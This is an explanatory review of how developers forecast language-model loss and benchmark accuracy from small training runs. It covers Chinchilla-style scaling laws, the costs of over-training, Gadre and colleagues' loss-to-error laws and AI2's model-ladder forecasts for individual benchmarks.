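# Predicting benchmark performance from small training runs: over-training laws and model ladders

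## Why benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss

Developers of large language models try to estimate how good a model will be before they train it by training much smaller models, fitting a formula to the results and extrapolating. They do this because large models are expensive to train. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out that a developer can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once, so its size and the amount of training text have to be right the first time.

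This kind of extrapolation works well for a model's error at predicting text, but less well for scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding used to compare models. Two 2024 papers, one by Gadre and colleagues and one by Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), proposed ways to predict the score from the error. Both start from an older law for the error.

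### The scaling law for loss

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all the tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

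Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the usual estimate of training compute. The forward pass takes about 2N arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per token, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice that. The total is about 6N per token, so training compute is C ≈ 6ND. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a fuller count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the two differed by at most 10 percent.

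The law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 training runs is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because even an ideal predictor cannot predict with certainty which word a writer will pick next. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, which longer training would not remove. The third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The constants A, B, α and β are fitted, and they depend on the data and the type of model.

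For a fixed budget C, a larger N means a smaller D, so one term shrinks while the other grows. The loss is lowest somewhere between the extremes, and training at that point is called compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters would need 20 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion would need 205 billion. They then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with roughly the compute that their company, DeepMind, had used for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

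The constants in the 2022 paper need a correction. Taken at face value they imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the paper's own advice. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the discrepancy to a fitting routine that had stopped too early. They refitted the law to 240 runs whose values they read off a published plot, and got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

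which puts the optimum back near 20. With these constants, ten times the parameters cut the size term by a little over half. The table applies the formula to Gopher, to Chinchilla and to a much smaller model trained for far longer.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 0.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 15 trillion |
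| Tokens per parameter | 1 | 20 | 1,875 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0×10^23 | 5.9×10^23 | 7.2×10^23 |
| Size term | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.173 |
| Data term | 0.132 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.02 |
| FLOPs per token in use (2N) | 560 billion | 140 billion | 16 billion |

### Why developers over-train

The small model in the last column took more training compute than Chinchilla and has a worse loss, but it needs only about a ninth of the compute for each token it reads or writes in use (bottom row). That saving adds up, because a popular model may process trillions of tokens. The small model has the proportions of the smallest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that Meta deliberately trained its smaller models well past the compute-optimal point, because they then beat compute-optimal models that take the same compute to run.

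Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, quantify the trade-off by minimising the total compute for training and usage, counting 6N operations for each training token and 2N for each token in use. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model, and expects 2 trillion tokens of use, saves 17 percent of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. They also trained 47 models, at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that extra data kept helping, but that the gains came more slowly than the usual formula implies. A law fitted only to runs at up to 100 tokens per parameter overstated the benefit of further data, so the 2.02 in the table is probably a little optimistic.

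Developers now often let a model attempt a problem many times, which gives them another, newer reason to over-train. A model with 7 billion parameters can make ten attempts with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) added the number of attempts to the optimisation and found that the best choice moved far into over-training, although its experiments only used models with fewer than a billion parameters.

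Over-training is now normal. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collected published figures for 257 base models. Among the dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median number of training tokens per parameter was about 6,800 for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. A forecast that holds only at 20 tokens per parameter applies to few of the models people use.

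### From loss to a multiple-choice score

Chinchilla's results show that benchmark scores follow loss only loosely. Its loss was lower than Gopher's on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts from different sources. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6 percent, up from Gopher's 60.0, but the change varied widely by subject. Anatomy gained 14 points, machine learning did not change, and college mathematics fell from 37 to 32 percent. Some of this variation is surely noise, and some comes from the way multiple-choice tests convert probabilities into scores.

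A benchmark might ask "Which material conducts electricity best?" and offer the options copper, rubber, cotton and marble. Under ranked classification, scoring software attaches each option to the question in turn, computes the probability that the model gives to that option's text, adjusts for its length, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. The model does not write an answer. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) noted in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluations, that smaller base models need this format, whereas larger models can handle the ordinary format with lettered options. Researchers who extrapolate from small models therefore more or less have to use ranked classification.

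The same probabilities also give a loss for the benchmark. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) defines this task loss as the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer's text divided by that text's length in bytes. If a model gives "copper" a probability of 0.04, the loss is 4.64 bits over six bytes, or 0.77 bits per byte. Unlike accuracy, this loss doesn't depend on the probabilities of the other three options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) argued in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that accuracy's dependence on the incorrect options makes it less predictable.

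They traced the score through each step that produces it. It starts as the log-likelihood of the right answer. Exponentiating that gives the answer's probability among everything the model might have written after the question, which is 0.04 for copper in the example. The scoring then discards every continuation except the four options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. If rubber has 0.03, and cotton and marble have 0.005 each, copper's share is 0.04 out of 0.08, or 50 percent. Finally, the scoring keeps only which option is most probable. That is copper, so the question counts as correct.

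Now suppose a larger model gives copper a probability of 0.06 and rubber 0.07, perhaps because rubber and electricity often occur together in text about insulation. (These figures are invented for illustration.) Task loss has improved from 0.77 to 0.68 bits per byte, but copper's share has dropped to 43 percent and the answer now counts as wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues gave a more extreme example with four options. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 scores 1 if the rest is spread evenly over the wrong options and 0 if it is all on one of them. Knowing how the probability of the right answer scales is therefore not enough to predict the score.

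To measure how much each step weakened the link between score and compute, they tested five families of openly available models, including Pythia (eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters), Cerebras-GPT and AI2's OLMo, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the right answer. Exponentiating the log-likelihood left the ranking of the models unchanged, so it did not change rank correlations. Rescaling the resulting probability to the available answer options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40 percent, and converting to accuracy lowered it further. The metrics had the same order, from most to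 least predictable, in at least 82 percent of the tested combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that replacing accuracy with the Brier score brought back almost none of the lost correlation, because the correlation is lost earlier, when the wrong options enter the calculation. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the options' shares of the probability and the ideal of 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. The result counts against the popular remedy of replacing all-or-nothing accuracy with a smoother score, which earlier work had suggested would make sudden jumps disappear.

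Schaeffer and colleagues thought that shifts of probability among the wrong options also matter for a benchmark's average over hundreds of questions. Such a shift changes the mark on a question only if a wrong option is close to overtaking the right answer, so they argued that there is no reason for the shifts to cancel out. This argument is weaker than their measurements, because they calculated correlations question by question and did not test how far a forecast of a benchmark's average would miss. They also found that probability on the wrong options tends to rise with probability on the right one, though with a spread of several orders of magnitude. If that spread keeps a similar shape from one model to the next, average accuracy could still follow average task loss along a stable curve.

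How reliably task performance follows pretraining loss seems to vary a good deal. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data on this relation and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes in the experimental setting could completely change the trend.

### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

By then, two companies had published forecasts for flagship models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not part of the training data. OpenAI fitted a formula based on compute alone, L(C) = aC^b + c, to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began and reported that it was highly accurate.

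The company then tried a benchmark, HumanEval, which consists of Python programming problems. Here the smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the fitted relation was

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six buckets according to how smaller models had done on them, and registered its predictions before training ended. The report plots the third-easiest bucket, where GPT-4 came out very close to the line. The other buckets went almost as well, except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

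By Schaeffer and colleagues' account, OpenAI had picked a favourable quantity. The log of a success rate resembles the log-likelihood at the predictable end of their chain, and a program that a model writes freely is not scored against a fixed list of wrong answers. The method also needs small models that sometimes succeed. A model that never solves a problem has a pass rate of zero, which has no logarithm, so OpenAI fitted only problems that the models could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. Nobody outside the company can redo the exercise, because the report omits GPT-4's size and training compute.

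In 2024, Meta used two steps to forecast how its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, would score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark. It first ran small training runs at budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs, kept the compute-optimal model at each budget, and fitted a linear relation between training compute and the length-normalised loss on the correct answers. It then fitted a sigmoid from that loss to accuracy, an S-shaped curve that is flat where the loss is high and models are guessing, steep in the middle, and flat again near a perfect score. The largest model used 3.8×10^25 FLOPs, 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small runs. Meta called the forecast "quite accurate" and said that it slightly underestimated the final result, but gave no figure for the error.

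That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but the test was lenient. Meta showed the result for only one benchmark. The flagship scored 96.9 percent on it after fine-tuning, which suggests that the forecast fell near the top of the curve, where even a sizeable error in the predicted loss changes accuracy very little. Meta also fitted the sigmoid using its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs, different data and a different tokenizer. A developer without large earlier models would have had less evidence for the upper part of the curve.

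The first step also takes compute as its only input and assumes a compute-optimal model, so it cannot make a prediction for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

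## Predicting over-trained models and their average benchmark error

A forecast for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs a formula that takes the amount of over-training as an input. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) supplied one in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. Their first law predicts a model's loss from its training compute and its token multiplier M, the number of training tokens per parameter (M = D/N, though one caption in the 2024 version misprints it as N/D). Their second law predicts the model's average error on a set of benchmarks from that loss.

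### The loss law with a token multiplier

The first law is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula in different variables. Since C = 6ND and D = MN, compute equals 6MN², which gives

N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6)

Gadre and colleagues assume that α = β, in line with the earlier finding that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. With η = α/2, the two terms of the old formula become

A/N^α = A·6^η·M^η·C^−η and B/D^α = B·6^η·M^−η·C^−η

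Writing a for A·6^η and b for B·6^η, the law is

L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η)C^−η

A larger M raises the first term in the brackets and lowers the second.

Moving E to the left and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log(aM^η + bM^−η) − η log C

On a plot with logarithmic axes, models with the same M therefore lie on a straight line of slope −η, and changing M shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. Gadre and colleagues saw these parallel lines in their results for models with 11 to 411 million parameters and 20 to 640 tokens per parameter, and proposed the law to explain them. If α and β differ, the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters changes with the compute budget, but the lines stay parallel as long as one measures over-training as a multiple of that ratio.

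The law also gives the price of over-training. The bracket is smallest where its two terms are equal, at M* = (b/a)^(1/2η). If M is r times M*, one term grows by r^η and the other shrinks by the same factor, so at equal compute the reducible loss is multiplied by

(r^η + r^−η)/2 = cosh(η ln r)

The fitted values of η were 0.121, 0.136 and 0.127 on three training datasets. For r = 32, these give factors of 1.09, 1.11 and 1.10, so training at 32 times the optimal ratio adds only about 10% to the reducible loss at any compute budget. Roughly doubling the compute would offset this increase, giving a model with the same loss as the compute-optimal model at the original budget and about a quarter of its parameters.

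This calculation slightly underestimates the loss increase from over-training if the starting point is 20 tokens per parameter. The fitted constants put the optimum at 3.4, 7.4 and 5.9 tokens per parameter. Under the fit with η = 0.136, going from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter at equal compute raises the reducible loss by 18 percent, rather than the 11 percent calculated above.

### Testing the loss forecasts

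Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to test the law. They used three datasets: C4 (web text filtered for English), RedPajama (a larger mixed collection) and RefinedWeb (also drawn from the web). Models of the four smallest sizes were trained on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. The 1.4-billion-parameter models were trained on either 20 tokens per parameter or as many as the dataset allowed without repetition, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models on 20. Unless stated otherwise, loss is measured on held-out C4 text, whatever the training data.

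They fitted the law to five of these models per dataset. Four had between 11 and 411 million parameters and were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The fifth had 11 million parameters, was trained on 320 tokens per parameter, and took about 1 percent of the compute used for the fit. All the evidence about over-training came from this fifth model. Without it, they could not have estimated a and b separately, because at a single value of M, a and b affect the loss only through the value of the whole bracket.

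The forecasts were still good. For models trained on RedPajama, the law's loss predictions were off by 0.7 percent both for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens (M = 640) and for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens (M = 20). The published constants give predictions of about 2.54 and 2.46, so the errors were around 0.02. The five small runs together took 2.4×10^19 FLOPs, about 300 times less than the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 240 times less than the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

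The factor of 300 does not include the earlier search for good configurations. Gadre and colleagues first trained 435 small models with different widths, depths and batch sizes, set aside a group that did better than the trend, and chose four configurations that followed it closely. A developer probably could not skip this search. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many training settings they tried at each size. They could not see a law with 4 or 16 settings. The law was imprecise with 64 and became accurate only with 256.

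Five runs are also very few for a law with four constants. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, proved that when α and β are nearly equal, very different size and data constants can fit runs at a single ratio equally well but give different predictions at other ratios. By their test, the ratios in Gadre and colleagues' grid are spread widely enough if each ratio carries equal weight. The default fit is less balanced because four of its five runs are at M = 20.

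*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) independently fitted the ordinary additive formula to runs from the released data, holding out the tenth that used the most compute. The typical error on the held-out runs was about 3.7 percent, which is still useful accuracy for predicting loss but five times the headline error.

### Where the loss law broke

Models trained on 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend. The fitted law puts the optimum close to this ratio, but these models were worse than those trained on 10 to 80 tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues suggested that this happened because they had fitted the law only to models with at least 20 tokens per parameter and had tuned the training settings only at 20.

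The choice of test text mattered more. Models trained on C4 had seen little code, and the law's predictions of their loss on programming languages were often far off, especially for larger and more over-trained models. The same happened on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text in which a placeholder replaces rare words. Errors were much smaller on German text, which C4's filter also removes, reaching at most 7.6 percent. Nobody seems to have a good explanation for why loss on German is easier to predict than loss on code.

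The law predicted the 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss on C4 to within 0.7 percent, but it was off by 15.4 percent even on held-out text from RedPajama, the dataset the model had trained on. The model did much better on that text than predicted. Gadre and colleagues suspected near-duplicates, since a model that trains on more of a dataset is more likely to have seen something very close to the test passages.

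The additive formula may be part of the problem. *Skaling* (2026) tested several laws on 112 high-compute runs from Farseer, a public collection of training runs, after fitting them to runs that used less compute. The additive law's error depended on the training ratio and was largest, at 3.47 percent, near the compute-optimal range. A law that lets model size and data interact cut the overall error 3.9-fold, to 0.60 percent. Parallel lines are therefore a good but inexact approximation.

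The tested ratios of tokens to parameters are also well below those in current practice. In the version published in 2025, Gadre and colleagues noted that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 lies outside their range. Training even a 1.4-billion-parameter model on as many tokens per parameter without repeating text would have taken 2.8 trillion tokens, more than any public dataset held at the time. Extrapolating to such ratios calls for care, because Sardana and colleagues found that laws fitted at low ratios overstate the benefit of further data.

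### From loss to average error

The second law covers the average top-1 error, which is the share of questions a model gets wrong, averaged over tasks with equal weight:

Err = ε − k·exp(−γL)

At a very high loss, the exponential is close to zero and the error is close to ε. As the loss falls, the exponential grows and the error drops faster and faster. Unlike Meta's sigmoid, this curve does not flatten near a perfect score. Since exp(L) is the perplexity, another common measure of how well a model predicts text, the law is also a power law in perplexity.

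For models trained on RedPajama, the fit was

Err = 0.857 − 2.21·exp(−0.715L)

The curve predicts an average error of 47.6 percent for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 49.8 percent for the over-trained 1.4-billion-parameter model, using the losses predicted by the first law. Its lowest possible error is about 26 percent, at the irreducible loss of 1.84, but the experiments don't test the curve at losses that low.

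Gadre and colleagues averaged benchmark error over 17 tasks. Their predictions were within 0.05 percent of the true error for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and within 3.6 percent, or just under 2 percentage points, for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Across nine models with at least 1.4 billion parameters, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.88. The table gives the relative errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models on all three datasets, with four individual tasks for comparison.

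| | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |
| Same, without the 1.4-billion model in the fit | 0.42% | 10.64% | 15.79% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 29.0% | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 16.8% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| HellaSwag (likeliest ending of a short text) | 79.6% | 25.7% | 82.0% |

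The 0.05 percent figure is partly due to luck. The first step missed this model's loss by 0.7 percent, which at that point on the curve shifts the predicted benchmark error by about half a percentage point. The final prediction was off by only about 0.02 percentage points, so the errors of the two steps must have almost cancelled. The 3.6 percent figure for the over-trained model is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy.

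The table's second row shows how much the prediction depends on one model. For the second law, Gadre and colleagues added a sixth model, with 1.4 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, to the five small ones. Leaving it out raised the error on RedPajama from 0.05 to 10.64 percent, or about 5 points of benchmark error. The published constants suggest that this is because the fit then has to extrapolate twice as far, into a part of the curve steeper than the part the five small models cover. The largest of those five has a loss of about 3.2, the added model about 2.8 and the 6.9-billion-parameter target about 2.5.

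Forecasting benchmark error therefore takes more compute than forecasting loss. The runs for the loss law took about 100 hours on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and those for the error law took about 1,000. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model took 17,000 hours, and forecasting its benchmark error still used about 20 times less compute than training it.

### Why the average is easier than its parts

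Predictions of HellaSwag's error rate were off by 26 to 82 percent of the true value, while predictions of the average that includes it were off by 3 percent at most. The fits for individual benchmarks were also erratic. For models trained on C4, leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit reduced the prediction error on ARC-Easy from 29 to 0.9 percent but raised it on OpenBookQA from 17 to 96 percent. A curve with three constants fitted to six points can easily bend the wrong way when one point is noisy.

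Averaging helps because some tasks come out better than predicted and others worse. If the prediction errors were independent and of similar size, averaging over 17 tasks would shrink the typical error about fourfold. Averaging also smooths the relationship between loss and performance. On some tasks the models improve steadily as loss falls, while on others, such as a set of computer-science problems, they improve suddenly. If these sudden improvements happen at different losses, the average across tasks can still change gradually.

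The small tasks benefit most. One of the 17 has only 32 questions, so a single lucky guess changes its score by 3 points, but it counts as much as HellaSwag with its 10,042 questions. (HellaSwag actually counts twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without.)

The choice of tasks also matters. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored 10 points or more above chance. This removed tasks, including MMLU, on which small models only guess and whose scores don't help predict how a larger model will perform.

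They checked how much the result depended on this cut-off. With all 46 tasks, the prediction error for the 6.9-billion-parameter models was below 3 percent, and it stayed below 10 percent until the cut-off was so strict that only about six tasks remained. So the low error did not come from choosing those 17 tasks. But the average over 46 is easier to predict than it looks, because a task on which both the small models and the target model score at chance contributes a constant. That average would also miss when a larger model starts to score above chance.

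A forecast of the average is useful for deciding whether a training recipe is worth its cost, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will be good at a particular task, such as reading comprehension. Gadre and colleagues left individual tasks to later work, and AI2 took them up with its model ladder. Gadre and colleagues also tested only base models, so their results do not cover how over-training affects later fine-tuning.

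### How many tasks follow the curve

Lourie and colleagues reexamined the same 46 tasks individually. On 18 of them, the source of their 39 percent figure, performance followed a smooth curve as a function of loss. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, improved and then declined (or the reverse), jumped suddenly, or showed a very noisy trend or none.

The 39 percent is the share of tasks whose curves look regular, not a measure of how far a forecast would miss. Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in another set of models, where the test had a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a clearer trend in Gadre and colleagues' results than in the other models, whose losses covered too narrow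 a range to show one. For one of the 46 tasks, the evaluation software used in at least some of the original experiments had the wrong answers marked as correct. Better measurement would presumably raise the 39 percent, though Lourie and colleagues are right that a developer can't assume a given task will follow a regular curve.

They found a second problem with the choice of validation text, the held-out text used to measure the loss. When they measured the loss on C4 text, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, than models trained on C4. The order reversed when they measured the loss on code.

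Both comparisons used the same models and CoQA scores, and differed only in the horizontal axis. A model trained on English web text predicts code badly, so at any given loss on code it will tend to be a stronger model of English than one trained on a lot of code, and to score higher on an English benchmark. Comparing two training datasets at equal loss can therefore favour either one, depending on the text used to measure loss.

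Loss predicts performance much more reliably when the training data stays the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, or copies of models saved during training. They changed one factor at a time and plotted the loss on benchmark answers against the loss on ordinary text. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly. Changing the model's size, the optimizer settings or the length of text the model reads at once made almost no difference. Changing the tokenizer usually made little difference, and so did replacing the transformer, the standard design, with Mamba, a quite different one.

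Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should thus do about equally well on a benchmark, even if one is small and over-trained and the other is large and compute-optimal. Gadre and colleagues' method depends on this because its second law takes the loss as its only input. In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues call this regularity the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and build their own method on it, though they still cite the 39 percent figure.

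However, this evidence is for task loss, not accuracy. Mamba never did better than chance on ARC Challenge in these experiments, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve as closely as it did on other tasks. Predicting accuracy from task loss is still a separate step, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the predictability disappears there.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replace the fixed curve with a small neural network trained on published training runs to forecast accuracy. Given the first 20 percent of a new run, the network's forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for fitted S-curves. However, the method can't be used until the expensive run has started.

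Because each curve applies only to a fixed training dataset, a developer making forecasts before training can use the same curve for different model sizes and training lengths, but has to fit a new one after changing the data. This is a practical limit because developers often train small models to compare datasets.

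## Predicting individual benchmarks with a ladder of small models

Gadre and colleagues could forecast average performance over 17 tasks but not performance on each task, partly because they fitted each task's curve to only six models. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast performance on eight individual multiple-choice benchmarks. They replaced the loss on web text with the task loss, which measures how well a model predicts a benchmark's correct answers, and they had far more data on how accuracy depends on loss.

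### The ladder and its targets

A model ladder is a fixed set of small models that share the data and design of the large model a developer wants to build. AI2's ladder has four sizes, with 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. AI2 trained four models of each size, on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the compute-optimal number of tokens, which it took to be 20 per parameter. The 16 models were therefore trained on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter.

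The targets were two of AI2's OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. By the 6ND estimate, the whole ladder took about 5.3×10^21 FLOPs, which is just under 1 percent of the two targets' combined compute and about 3 percent of the smaller target's. The largest ladder run used almost two-fifths of the ladder's compute, so dropping it would be the easiest way to reduce the total, but it is also the run closest to the targets in scale.

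The two target models used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run, and they were trained on about 570 and 385 tokens per parameter. The forecasts therefore extrapolate in both model size and over-training.

### From size and data to accuracy

The first step uses Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with L now standing for the task loss in bits per byte. Each benchmark gets its own five constants. The second step turns the task loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, as Meta had done for Llama 3:

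Acc = b + a/(1 + exp(−k(L − L₀)))

Here a and b set the upper and lower limits, L₀ is the loss at which the curve is steepest, and k sets how steep it is.

The first step can use only the 16 finished models. Towards the end of training, developers lower the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the loss drops as they do. A checkpoint from halfway through a long run therefore has a higher loss than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens, and including it would skew the fit of a formula that takes D as an input. The second step does not involve D, so it can use a checkpoint's task loss whether or not the run has finished. Bhagia and colleagues could therefore fit the sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints.

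The first step needs both N and D because the targets are over-trained. The 7-billion-parameter target used 1.7×10^23 FLOPs. The same compute would train a 37-billion-parameter model on 750 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants for ordinary loss, the 7-billion-parameter model's reducible loss is about 19 percent higher than the larger model's. A formula with compute as its only input would predict the same score for both.

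### A forecast for MMLU

For the 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the published constants give a size term of 0.208, a data term of 0.095 and an irreducible loss of 0.45:

L = 0.208 + 0.095 + 0.45 = 0.753 bits per byte

The size term is more than twice the data term, as expected for an over-trained model. Even unlimited further data would lower the loss by only 0.095. The sigmoid for MMLU converts a loss of 0.753 into an accuracy of about 51.5 percent.

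The model scored about 49.2 percent, so this forecast is 2.3 points too high. Bhagia and colleagues used the unrounded constants, and their forecast was within 0.6 points. Rounding matters a lot when the exponents apply to numbers in the billions. An exponent rounded to two decimal places can be off by up to 0.005. Since 7 billion to the power of 0.005 is 1.12, that error can change the size term by 12 percent, or 0.025 bits per byte. Anyone who wants to reuse a published scaling law should look for the unrounded constants or refit the law.

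### How far the forecasts held

In the 2025 revision, the forecasts for both targets were within about 2 points of the true accuracy on four benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and Social IQa (reasoning about social situations). The HellaSwag forecasts were clearly better than those of Gadre and colleagues, which missed the error rate by at least a quarter of its true value.

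On ARC-Challenge, the forecasts were off by 10 to 11 points. The average error over all eight benchmarks was 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger, so the forecasts for the four difficult benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA) must have been off by roughly 6 to 8 points on average. A forecast with an error that large would be useless for choosing between two reasonable training recipes, though it could still show that a planned model will be far too weak.

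The average error hardly grew between the two targets, although the larger one used more than twice as much compute. This suggests that the fitted curves were already wrong for some benchmarks at the smaller target, and that extrapolating further was not the main problem.

Developers would like to know in advance which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much each benchmark's results fluctuated between checkpoints of a small model. Across ten benchmarks, these fluctuations had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step, so large fluctuations are a reason to distrust the sigmoid. This check needs no extra training because the checkpoints already exist. However, developers care about the error of the whole forecast, and the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.3 with that, so a benchmark with small fluctuations can still have a poor forecast.

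The choice of loss may matter less than the emphasis on task loss suggests. When Bhagia and colleagues used ordinary loss on C4 text as the intermediate step instead of task loss, the average error was lower. This fits Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that different losses move together as long as the training data stays the same. With C4 loss, a developer can also use one loss forecast for every benchmark. Task loss still has the advantage of not depending on which validation text the developer picks.

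All these results are for ranked classification. Small models can't reliably handle the ordinary format of answering with a letter, so their scores in that format are of almost no use for fitting the sigmoid. To forecast those scores, Bhagia and colleagues needed data from 25 to 50 percent of the target's training run. A developer would have to start the run to get such a forecast, but could still use it to decide whether to finish.

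### Whether two steps are needed

By 2026 the two-step fit was established enough for *Item Response Scaling Laws* to call it the "traditional approach". The obvious alternative is to predict accuracy without first predicting the loss.

Bhagia and colleagues tried this by substituting their first formula into their second. The constants k and L₀ then merge with A, B and E, which leaves seven constants to fit at once:

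Acc = b + a/(1 + exp(A′/N^α + B′/D^β + E′))

They found the single formula less robust than predicting in two steps. The main text reports misses of more than 30 points, although in an appendix the single formula is worse on only four of the eight benchmarks. Its lower robustness is unsurprising, because it takes D as an input and so cannot make proper use of unfinished runs. Sixteen finished models are also few for fitting seven constants, especially when some score close to chance.

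Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, came to the opposite conclusion with a much simpler formula. Working at Apple, they fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute with two constants per benchmark:

−log Q = A/C^α

This gives an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 at very low compute to 1 at very high compute. On multiple-choice tests, a model gets some questions right by guessing, so they first rescaled accuracy to make chance 0 and a perfect score 1. They estimated the chance level from ten tiny models.

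For example, if a model scores 62.5 percent on a four-option test, halfway between chance and perfect, then Q is 0.5 and −log Q is 0.69. If α were 0.2 (an invented value), a model with 6.7 times the compute would have a −log Q of 0.47, so Q would be 0.62 and the predicted score would be about 72 percent.

The formula closely resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-4 on HumanEval, but Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm of the average score, whereas OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the scores on individual problems. Krajewski and colleagues can therefore keep problems that small models never solve, as long as a model does better than chance overall.

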